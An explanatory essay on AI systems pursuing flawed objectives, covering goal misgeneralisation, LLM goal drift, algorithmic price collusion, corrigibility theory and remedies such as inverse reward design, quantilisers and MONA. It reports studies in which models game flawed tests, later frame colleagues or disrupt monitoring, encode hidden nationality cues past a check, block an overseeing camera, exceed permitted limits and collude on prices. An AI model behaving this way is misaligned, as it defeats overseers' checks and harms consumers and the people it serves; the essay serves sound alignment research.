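The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks Christiano's conclusion is much stronger than the argument for it supports. He argues that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, and that people tend to restrict uses that turn out badly. A slow catastrophe would give people time to act and an unusually strong motive to do so. He also has three more specific doubts.

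- **Capability:** a system that could chase a measure to extremes while creative people tried to stop it would need broad, flexible reasoning. Such a system could probably also learn vague goals, so nobody would have to restrict it to simple measures.
- **Competition:** large technology companies hold huge cash reserves, and governments can punish them. Ngo sees the economy as driven mainly by innovation, which is hard to measure, so he doubts that firms must pursue crude measures to survive.
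- **Direction:** millions of systems with different simple goals might mostly cancel each other out instead of pushing society one way.

Christiano accepts that AI may bring great benefits, but he worries about who or what steers the future in the long run. People could become richer while losing influence over it. On competition, he argues that organisations pursue a mixture of goals, and that those with measurable goals act more consistently and so tend to gain resources. Long-term survival and profit are measurable, so a company can be patient and still pursue a measurable goal.

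Ngo and Christiano also disagree about how well people can check these systems. Ngo points out that society can study a system in use far more thoroughly than a developer can score each training example. Whole academic fields might spend years on its effects, and a system trained on quick scores would have had little practice at fooling such researchers. Christiano answers that careful evaluation is still a measurement, and that a system that looks good to evaluators after a week may learn to look good after a year without necessarily doing good.

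During the exchange, Ngo became more sympathetic to Christiano's view once he realised that Christiano was describing systems with a detailed understanding of the world. Christiano agreed that the outcome depends on how training generalises to new situations, and thought parts of his own story were probably unrealistic.

Later experiments partly support both Ngo and Christiano. As Ngo would expect, GPT-5.4 correctly interpreted a loose instruction to avoid collusion and followed it. But the instruction lowered profit, so competition discourages firms from giving it, which fits Christiano's view. This pressure looks strongest where margins are thin and weakest in the rich companies that Ngo has in mind.

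### Can buyers, competitors and courts correct the measure?

Even if every system pursues profit, outside forces might keep profit in line with what people want. Buyers can leave a bad seller, new firms can undercut expensive ones, and courts can punish fraud and cartels. Market economies already handle profit-seeking companies this way, and it often works.

Buyers can only punish sellers for bad conduct they notice. AI shopping agents might help by comparing thousands of offers and reading the small print, but sellers can adapt to them. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a finding that online platforms and sellers, each learning separately, can come to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Consumers lose out even though the platforms and sellers have made no agreement.

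Competition limits high prices more effectively than hidden harms. A new seller can attract customers by charging less, and the results on fragile collusion suggest that a few such sellers could make a large difference. Avoiding deception gives a seller no equally visible advantage unless customers can verify that the seller is honest.

Competition law has the most trouble with tacit collusion. Explicit price-fixing is a crime, but the major economies mostly allow firms to watch each other's prices and respond. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that the law tolerates this because tacit collusion is hard for people to sustain, and that AI agents remove that difficulty. Defenders of current law reply that it would be odd to hold software to a stricter standard than a human manager, and that courts already know how to draw inferences from economic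 evidence.

Prosecutors looking for proof of intent may not find it in an agent's written reasoning. Researchers altered the DeepSeek model's internal activity to make its pricing more or less collusive. The profit gain ranged from 1 to 78 per cent, but another language model that read the reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32 to 34 per cent throughout. The reasoning was a slightly better guide when the prompt openly told the agents to collude, and the estimate then rose to 42 per cent. Unaltered agents may behave differently, but an innocent-looking transcript is weak evidence that prices are competitive.

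California has already passed a law that makes it easier to bring a collusion case without direct evidence of a conspiracy. Fish and colleagues quote an American antitrust official who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". A rule based on outcomes would avoid the need to prove intent, but regulators would have to know the competitive price. Researchers can calculate that price in the simulations because they wrote the demand formula. The German study instead compared stations that had adopted the software with stations that had not, which will no longer be possible once every station uses it.

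## Is the fault in the objective given or in the goal learned?

The fault can lie in either. Checking whether the harmful behaviour scored well on the stated objective in the situation where it happened usually shows which. If it did, the objective is wrong, as with the clinic that drops its diabetic patients to treat more people per pound. If it scored badly, the system either learned a different goal or failed to act consistently on the right one. The two faults can be hard to tell apart in practice, partly because a flawed objective in training can also change how a model behaves elsewhere.

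### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the end, missing the coin.

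The reward in this case contained no mistake. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the case to show that a system can learn a wrong goal even from a perfect specification. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not favour the first goal over the second. More data of the same kind doesn't help. In *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent learned the wrong goal from 100,000 levels because the coin was at the end of all of them.

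Varied training data helps. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent made the mistake less often when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by practising on the new levels without any information about rewards there.

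The original CoinRun agent is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because it competently pursued the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo et al., 2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralisation, where the system is incompetent in the new situation, like an agent that runs straight into an enemy. A system that predicts the consequences of its actions better will make fewer such blunders. But if it has learned the wrong goal, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing that goal.

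### One budget, three faults

Suppose the clinic's health authority replaces the objective of patients per pound with a better one, which counts a walk-in visit as one unit of good and a year of diabetes care as 30. The system trains on records from ordinary years, when £1,000 buys 40 units at the walk-in desk and 60 in the diabetes service. Then an epidemic makes each walk-in visit worth three units, so £1,000 buys 120 units there.

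If the system has learned "fund diabetes care", it will keep funding it, perhaps very skilfully. It might hire good nurses and find people with undiagnosed diabetes, but its £1 million will buy 60,000 units of good when it could have bought 120,000.

A system can also have the right goal and still fail. It might correctly put the walk-in desk first in its plans, but submit budgets that shift priority between the two services from month to month for no reason.

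| Version of the system | Score on its stated objective | Decisions when the same situation recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective: patients per pound | High | The same |
| Right objective, wrong learned goal: fund diabetes care | Low | The same |
| Right goal, incoherent action | Low | Different each time |

The test works only after somebody has judged the behaviour to be bad. In the vending simulation, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud. If fraud would have been profitable, refusing lowered its score, but few people would call the refusal a fault.

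Language models have at least two stated objectives, the reward in training and the instruction in the prompt, so anyone diagnosing a failure has to specify which one they mean. Sonnet 3.7 was supposed to make a profit from Anthropic's office shop, but it gave away discounts instead. It pursued the wrong goal if judged by the instruction. But if its training rewarded agreeable answers, the training objective may have favoured the discounts, and the fault would then be in that objective.

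*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that the first two faults can also occur together. A system trained to maximise patients per pound might learn to fund the walk-in desk, and keep funding it after a telephone service becomes cheaper per patient. It would then fail to maximise patients per pound, which was already the wrong objective.

### Too much of a good thing

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models could keep two quantities near target levels while random events pushed them up and down, much as a body regulates its temperature and blood sugar. At each step, the model chose how much to add to each quantity, then saw the new levels and a reward that fell if either quantity was too low or too high. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, each ran ten trials of 100 steps.

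Both models often did well for a while and then began to accumulate one of the quantities. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini had let the second quantity rise to 287 units above its target by step 28. From step 31 it added 15 units, then 20, then 25. With a few interruptions, it kept increasing the amount until it was adding 325 units at step 99. The second quantity finished 10,978 units above its target, while the first was only three units off target.

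In another task, the models could collect a total of up to ten units per step of two goods, each of which became less valuable the more they had of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, but from step 11 it collected only the first good, ten units per step, and ended with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the second. An explicit hint about balance helped considerably, but in one trial with the hint, GPT-4o mini still abandoned one of the goods by step 6.

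These models scored badly on the reward they were shown, so a misspecified instruction does not explain their failures. They mostly succeeded when they had only one quantity to regulate, which suggests they understood what a target was. Their context windows were also far from full when the failures began.

It is harder to say whether the models had learned a goal of getting more. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may default to maximising because reinforcement learning usually rewards it, or may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. Copying fits better with a third task, in which the models harvested food from a supply that regrew. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept cycling through harvests of two, three and four units while 20 units were available, whereas a general tendency to maximise would have led it to take more.

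Under another of their hypotheses, the instruction in the experiment was sound and the fault lies in the training objective. Developers may train models on a plain sum of several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. An extra unit of one reward then always makes up for a lost unit of the other, so a model has no reason to keep them in balance.

In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta leave open whether the fault lies in the objective or in what the models learned. They also soften a claim in the original paper, now saying that models only sometimes neglected the second quantity. Some trials went well to the end, and the paper gives examples of failure but no overall failure rate.

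### Profit as a temporary goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its instructions over time. They had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news articles and emails from staff and stakeholders that argued for the other goal but never ordered the agents to switch. The researchers measured drift by comparing the share of its budget that an agent invested as instructed with the share in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent is a drift of 0.2.

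The agents drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when given a simple instruction to maximise profit, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 when given a simple instruction to cut emissions, so they did not tend to favour profit. The messages differed between the two versions, which may account for some of the gap. The stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal.

Some of this drift may have been reasonable. A fund manager who keeps getting complaints from the fund's own stakeholders has reason to suspect they want more than the written goal. When the researchers added a line telling the agents to ignore the other goal completely, drift fell significantly in every case.

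The agents had more trouble when they had to change course by themselves. In this version, they were supposed to pursue profit only until the fund reached a certain size, which took up to 64 quarters, and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 runs. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. An agent that keeps pursuing profit treats a means as an end, as in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, but here the instructions didn't reward the mistake.

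Agents were generally worse at selling the wrong stocks than at buying the right ones, even though their instructions were to sell them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost as it did in undisturbed runs, but kept more of its old stocks after longer profit phases. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal would probably have kept buying profitable stocks too, so Haiku's behaviour looks more like habit.

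To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single meaningless message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so the agents had not simply lost track of an instruction far back in the text. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agents' own replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier turns. But most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

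Habit may not fully explain GPT-4o mini's behaviour. When Arike and colleagues combined the change of goal with messages in favour of profit and asked the model at the end what its goal was, it usually named something close to profit. They advise against using their test to compare newer models because the best agent already made so few mistakes.

### Errors that serve no goal

An agent's errors may also follow no pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks at least 30 times each and divided their errors into a consistent part, bias, and an inconsistent part, variance:

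error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the walk-in desk should get 60 per cent of the clinic's budget. A system that always gives the desk 20 per cent is 40 points off, so its squared error is 1,600, all of it from bias. A system that gives the desk 20 per cent half the time and 100 per cent the other half has the same average squared error, but its average allocation is the correct 60 per cent, so all of its error comes from variance.

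The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions and programming. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The pattern also held between long and short attempts at the same task, even though the two were about equally accurate. This suggests that it doesn't arise only because harder tasks take longer.

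Larger models were not always more consistent. In the Qwen3 family, as the models grew, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions but tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

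A model can become less erratic overall even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If total error falls from 100 to 20 and variance's share rises from 30 to 60 per cent, variance still falls from 30 to 12.

Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is less reassuring for systems with economic objectives. The tasks in the study had known targets, and the researchers believe that misspecification played no meaningful part in them. Their framework splits bias into two further parts:

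- the difference between the intended objective and the training objective;
- the difference between the training objective and what the model does on average.

The clinic that maximises patients per pound has a bias from the objective it was given, while the one that learned to fund diabetes care has a bias from the goal it learned. As models become more capable, bias from the learned goal and variance should both shrink. Greater capability does not correct the objective, so Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from a badly specified objective would come to dominate.

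The vending machine simulations may already show this. Pihlakas and colleagues cite the original Vending-Bench study from 2025, in which every model had some runs that failed because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in a "meltdown" loop. The strongest models of 2026 usually finish the newer version with a large profit, and the main concern about them is misconduct that can raise their score. The two versions differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.

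Consistent errors also add up faster than random ones. If a system makes 100 payments that are each wrong by £1,000, the total will be off by £100,000 if every payment is too high, but typically by only about £10,000 if each is too high or too low at random. Random errors can still do lasting harm if a feedback loop preserves them, as when early luck decided which district got more patrols.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance too. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, while bias stayed the same. An agent in a real business often can't average attempts, because it can't take back an order or a payment and try again.

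### When cheating spreads

A wrong objective can also cause a model to learn bad behaviour that the objective never rewarded. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks in training later misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models, two Olmo and two GPT-OSS, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

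The four models trained on programming problems with flawed tests that they could pass without solving the problems. In one version, the prompt described the ways to cheat and told the models not to use them. All four learned to cheat anyway under most training settings. In the other version, the prompt did not mention cheating, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 invented documents that described the methods. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

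Cheating scored well on the training objective, so it was ordinary reward hacking. The later misconduct earned no reward in training, and its rate varied widely. After the second version, one copy of the smaller Olmo model misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials in a test about framing a colleague, but in only 4 per cent in a test about disrupting a monitoring system. It averaged 12.8 per cent over six tests. In the first version, the worst models averaged between 4 and 6.4 per cent, and the larger GPT-OSS model barely changed.

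Cheating can't explain all of this. The smaller Olmo model became slightly worse even after training with the cheats disabled. Reading the invented documents raised the larger Olmo and GPT-OSS models' scores before they had any chance to cheat. Golechha and colleagues conclude that their training produced cheating consistently but wider misconduct inconsistently. Their experiments used programming tasks, so they don't show whether a model trained to maximise profit would change the same way.

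Tracing misconduct to its source is even harder in a commercial model. When Anthropic investigated misaligned behaviour by its models in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, it could not identify a single root cause, and its audits before release had not warned of anything so severe. It has since added a test that gives a model a hacking exercise it cannot solve within the permitted limits, to see whether the model will exceed them.

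### Is understanding what people value enough?

AI safety researchers long worried that human values were too complicated for anyone to specify. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had weakened this concern because it could judge everyday outcomes about as sensibly as an ordinary person. Developers might be able to ask a model which outcome was better instead of writing down a formula for true utility. Barnett did not claim that this made AI safe.

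Critics, including the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. This is a good objection to the idea that understanding makes a model safe, but Barnett's claim was about specification. If a model's judgements are good enough, developers can use them as the objective for another system, regardless of what the first model would do if it were in charge.

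Opus 5 moved towards a cartel that it knew might be illegal, which supports the critics' distinction. But a model's understanding can still be useful if somebody asks it to apply what it knows. GPT-5.4, for example, followed an instruction not to collude.

Barnett's proposal has a different weakness, because a model that judges ordinary cases as well as a person does may still misjudge unusual ones. A system that searches hard for the highest score is likely to find those cases, because strict selection on an imperfect measure can favour options with large errors.

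Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, goes further and argues that language models don't maximise a single measure. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because it cares only about how many it makes. Heylighen thinks no real system could work this way, because it would have too many possible plans to compare. Even a 60-turn chess game with 30 possible moves per turn has 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves.

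Any practical system has to ignore nearly all of its options without examining them. Language models do this by choosing steps that would plausibly come next in human writing, which reflects human values as well as facts. Heylighen argues that a language model asked to make a paperclip factory more productive will therefore never suggest using people as raw material.

This is a good reason to doubt that an AI system will adopt bizarre plans, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will commit ordinary misconduct. People often bluff when they negotiate, so inventing a competitor's quote is a plausible next step for an agent haggling over the price of soda. The shortcuts a system uses to narrow its options don't have to be ethical. A chess program can discard most moves by considering only what helps it win. Training can also change which steps a model is likely to take, as it did when the Olmo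 models learned to cheat.

Heylighen himself warns against forcing a language model to maximise one measure. The stronger the pressure, he argues, the more likely the model is to exploit loopholes and ignore the other values it has learned. He also expects such a model to be less creative and less intelligent, which might limit the damage. But a company that trains an agent purely on profit applies this kind of pressure, so his argument is less reassuring about that agent than about a general-purpose assistant.

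## Which remedies work, and at what cost?

Several remedies reduce the harm from a wrong objective, at least in theory or in small experiments. Each requires information about true utility that the proxy leaves out, such as which neglected attribute matters most now or how a trusted person would behave. Most also reduce performance somewhat.

### Revising the objective as the world changes

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a fixed proxy drives the omitted attributes to their floors. They also prove that people can avoid this by changing the proxy in time, so that it always names the attributes that matter most at present. They measure how much an attribute matters by its sensitivity,

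(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly the true utility gained by spending one more unit of the budget on attribute i.

On the social platform, another unit of any attribute adds 1 to true utility and uses about 2sᵢ units of budget, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), which is highest for the scarcest attributes. In the starting state, (2, 2, 6, 6), the sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being. The designers' proxy, A + B, is therefore good at first.

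Under Theorem 3, such a proxy is safe when it consists of the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the system is efficient, meaning that it cuts an omitted attribute only as far as the proxy's gain requires. Close to the current state, any change that raises the proxy then also raises true utility, because it moves resources to where they do more good.

The guarantee is local because sensitivities change as the system acts. Once revenue and engagement pass 5, they are no longer the scarcest attributes, and the designers have to stop the system or switch the proxy to diversity and well-being, C + D.

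Proposition 4 extends this to repeated reviews. True utility keeps rising if people update the proxy at regular intervals and the system cannot leave the safe neighbourhood between reviews. Suppose revenue and engagement each rise by one unit a month. The platform's utility starts at 16, peaks at 20 after three months and reaches its lowest point after just over five. With a review every three months, people could update the proxy at the peak. If they waited six months, utility would already have fallen to 14.1. If the system worked twice as fast, it would need reviews twice as often.

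Without the efficiency assumption, the system could destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue. Proposition 3 shows that the designers can then guarantee nothing better than zero gain, which they get by switching the system off immediately.

Another option is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy omits. By Proposition 2, every gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility. On the platform, revenue and engagement would rise to 3.74 and stop there, giving a utility of 19.5, close to the maximum of 20. The result is this good only because the platform started with unused budget. The rule is also hard to apply, because the system must avoid changing many things that nobody has specified.

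Proposition 5 combines the two approaches. At each review the proxy names the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else fixed. This process converges on the best possible state. The platform gets there in four rounds:

| Round | Proxy | A | B | C | D | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| 1 | A + C | 5.48 | 2 | 5.48 | 6 | 18.95 |
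| 2 | B + D | 5.48 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.90 |
| 3 | A + B | 5 | 5 | 5.48 | 4.47 | 19.95 |
| 4 | C + D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Reviewers have to judge which attribute matters most at the moment, though they don't need a full formula for true utility. The attributes they compare include well-being, which is the hardest to measure. They also have to act on what they find, which the UK transplant service was slow to do.

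### Treating the objective as evidence

Revising a system's objective works only if the system allows it. A system that is certain of its objective has a reason to resist, because pursuing a new objective would usually lower its score on the old one. Some researchers therefore design systems that treat a stated objective as evidence of what people want.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the fact that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a reward if it produces good behaviour in those situations, judged by the designer's true values. If w is the true reward, the probability of the stated one is proportional to

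exp(β × average true reward, under w, of the behaviour it produces),

where β measures how good the designer is at the job. Bayes' rule then gives the system a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the clinic's system initially assigns equal probability to the health authority caring about patient numbers and caring about health. If the clinic offered only walk-in visits when the authority wrote its target, an authority with either goal could equally well have chosen patients per pound. The target is therefore no evidence of which goal the authority has. When a diabetes service opens, the probabilities are still 50–50, so the system has good reason to ask the authority before cutting the service.

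But suppose the clinic already had both services. An authority that cared about numbers might choose this target 90 per cent of the time, while one that cared about health might choose it only 10 per cent of the time. The system would then assign a 90 per cent probability to the authority caring about numbers, and would cut the diabetes service. Inverse reward design helps with situations the designer did not foresee, but if the designer makes a mistake about a foreseen situation, the system can treat that mistake as deliberate.

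Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrated the method with a robot that had to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass. Neither its training map nor its reward function included lava. On a new map with lava, a robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava, while one that tried to infer the true reward was uncertain about the value of lava and went around. Avoiding the lava required cautious planning as well as uncertainty, and a cautious robot will also avoid new things that would have turned out well.

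*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turns this idea into a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. The robot's payoff is the person's true reward, which the person knows and the robot does not. The robot therefore benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person may benefit from teaching it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applied the approach to building houses in the video game Minecraft, where the assistant had to infer the person's goal from their behaviour, out of about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

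### When the system misunderstands people

An assistant can interpret people's actions only if it has a model of how they choose. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a robot should learn from an action depends on the person's whole strategy, including what they would have done if they had wanted something else.

A wrong model of how people choose can be worse than no model. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are mistaken about which options a person had. Some of these mistakes do no harm on average, but others lead the robot to believe the opposite of the truth. For example, the clinic's diabetic patients may keep using the walk-in desk because the diabetes service has a six-month waiting list. A system that doesn't know about the list may conclude that they prefer the desk.

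People may also still be learning what they like. In simulations for *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a robot that assumed people already knew their preferences usually left them worse off than if it had not helped at all. A robot that allowed for learning generally did better, even when its model of how people learn was wrong.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) give some grounds for optimism. They show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person, so better psychology would produce better objectives. They also construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward when those assumptions fail.

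The same weakness affects shutdown. An assistant that is unsure what people want has a reason to obey an instruction to stop, because the instruction is evidence that it is doing harm. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that programming errors in the assistant's set of possible rewards can remove this reason. For instance, if every reward it considers possible favours carrying on, it learns nothing from the instruction. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistant will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the person never asks for a shutdown when it isn't needed and that the assistant knows everything the person has observed.

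*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving an agent several objectives in strict order of priority, an approach that doesn't depend on correctly inferring what people want. Keeping the off switch working comes before the task, so no amount of profit can justify disabling it. The paper proves that no single reward, added up over time, can make an agent meet all five of the usual criteria for accepting correction if the agent might be able to avoid shutdown or replace its own future rewards with larger ones. Someone still has to write the safety objectives correctly, but they are much shorter than a full description of what people value.

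### Limiting how hard the system optimises

If pursuing a proxy helps at first and harms later, the system can stop early. The platform's designers could halt it at (5, 5, 5, 5) and need no further revisions. To know when to stop, they need to measure true utility occasionally, for example by surveying users. Watching for a gradual decline may not work, because the true reward often fell suddenly in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

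A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits optimisation in another way. It takes a range of ordinary actions, such as the budgets a human manager might plausibly submit, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. If one in 10,000 of the manager's budgets would be disastrous, choosing from the top 1 per cent raises the risk to at most one in 100.

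The bound weakens quickly over long horizons. A system that picks from the top tenth of actions at each of ten steps could make a disastrous sequence up to 10 billion times as likely. Choosing among whole ten-step plans avoids this but requires a good supply of ordinary plans.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also keep the system close to ordinary behaviour. They start with a trusted policy and a proxy that has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters. With both gains over the trusted policy measured in standard deviations, they prove that

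true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² measures how much the new policy changes which situations arise. A χ² of 2 means that the situations the new policy enters are, on average, three times as common under it as under the trusted policy. Suppose r is 0.9 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 2, the true gain is at least 0.43. If χ² is 6, the lower bound is slightly negative, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

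Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on this formula in simulations adapted from Pan and colleagues. In the insulin task they reversed the roles of the two rewards, so the patient's health was the true reward and the proxy favoured spending less on insulin. The table gives the true reward in each case, where higher is better:

| Task | Trusted policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained on the proxy with the penalty | Trained on the true reward |
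|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented the collapse in all three tasks. In the traffic and insulin tasks, it captured about 85 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought. In the epidemic task it captured only 11 per cent, probably because the best policy there differs a lot from the trusted one. These figures are favourable because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a real designer could not check, although the penalty worked fairly well over a range of strengths.

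Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares the two policies' actions rather than the situations they lead to. This distinction matters more over long horizons. In the insulin task, a policy gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the trusted policy, but over time the patient's blood sugar moved far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions did not produce a better policy than the trusted one in that task.

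Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that Laidlaw and colleagues' method still relies too heavily on one proxy. They train the agent against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, which gave better worst-case results than the earlier method in five environments. But a correlation measured under the trusted policy does not restrict the true reward in situations that policy never enters, so an agent that enters them loses this protection too.

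Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, instead reduces a reward wherever the agent's own estimates conflict or human raters disagree. This method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in benchmark tasks with simulated raters, but it assumes that large errors come with large disagreements. At the clinic, everyone who counted the patients would get the same number, so no disagreement would reveal the error.

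### Diminishing returns and targets

Designers can also change the objective so that each extra £1,000 spent on a service counts for less than the last. Under the clinic's improved objective, every £1,000 buys 60 units of good in the diabetes service and 40 at the walk-in desk, so the system puts the whole budget into diabetes care and closes the desk. If the good done by each service grew with the square root of its budget instead, the best split would be 69 per cent for diabetes care and 31 per cent for the desk.

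Diminishing returns balance only the goals included in the objective. Even if the platform's proxy gave less credit for each additional unit of revenue and engagement, diversity and well-being would still fall to zero because the proxy would give them no credit.

A target can protect omitted attributes because the system gains nothing by exceeding it. If the platform's system aims for 5 units each of revenue and engagement and wastes nothing, it stops at the best state. With targets of 7, it ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is back to 16. Choosing the right target takes much the same knowledge as choosing when to stop. The system must also be able to hold a target, and the two small language models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested often failed to do so.

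### Rewarding progress without rewarding delay

In Marklund and colleagues' three-state example, a bonus of 1 for every step in the intermediate state led the agent to stay there forever. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell had published a way to avoid this kind of error in 1999. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s) that reflects how promising it is, and adds a bonus for every move from s to s′ of

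F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(first state), because the intermediate terms cancel. If potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows, so over an unlimited future the total doesn't depend on what the agent does. The bonus can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

Suppose the intermediate state has a potential of 1, the other states have 0 and γ is practically 1. The agent gains 1 when it enters the intermediate state and loses 1 when it leaves. Staying there still yields only the true reward of −1 per step, while completing the round still yields 0.19 per step, so the agent completes the round. The charity with the building fund could similarly credit its system with a pound for every pound that enters the fund and deduct a pound for every pound that leaves.

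With a fixed horizon, the final potential no longer vanishes. A charity that judged its system on 31 December would reward it for having a full fund that day. Setting the final potential to zero solves this. Potential-based shaping also preserves any error in the original reward, so it would not help the patients that the clinic's system neglects.

A system that learns its reward from people's choices has to separate their goals from their beliefs. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Henrik Marklund and Benjamin Van Roy assume that people compare two sequences of events by the rewards within each plus the rewards they expect to follow. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, the system can attribute her choice partly to the health she expects later, without concluding that she enjoys vegetables. Marklund and Van Roy prove that a system using this model can recover a suitable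 reward even if the person's beliefs about the future are wrong. The proof covers idealised choices, and real people may be less consistent.

### Shortening the horizon

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address harmful plans that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to everything that follows from it. Their method adjusts an action only according to

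immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to do things that pay off in the future, but only if the overseer can see why they would. It gains nothing from setting up a trick whose benefits arrive at a later step.

They compared this method with ordinary training in three tasks:

- **Programming:** a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set of good ones.
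- **Loans:** a model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
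- **Boxes:** a simple agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long enough horizon, it blocked the camera and pushed in two. With MONA, it pushed in one.

The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan task, when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the agent again hid nationality in the summary's tone. A company using this method would therefore have to reward its agent for plans that managers expect to work, not for the profit those plans made. This is a serious drawback for a business, because profits often show that a manager's forecast was wrong. The agent would also miss good strategies that no manager understood.

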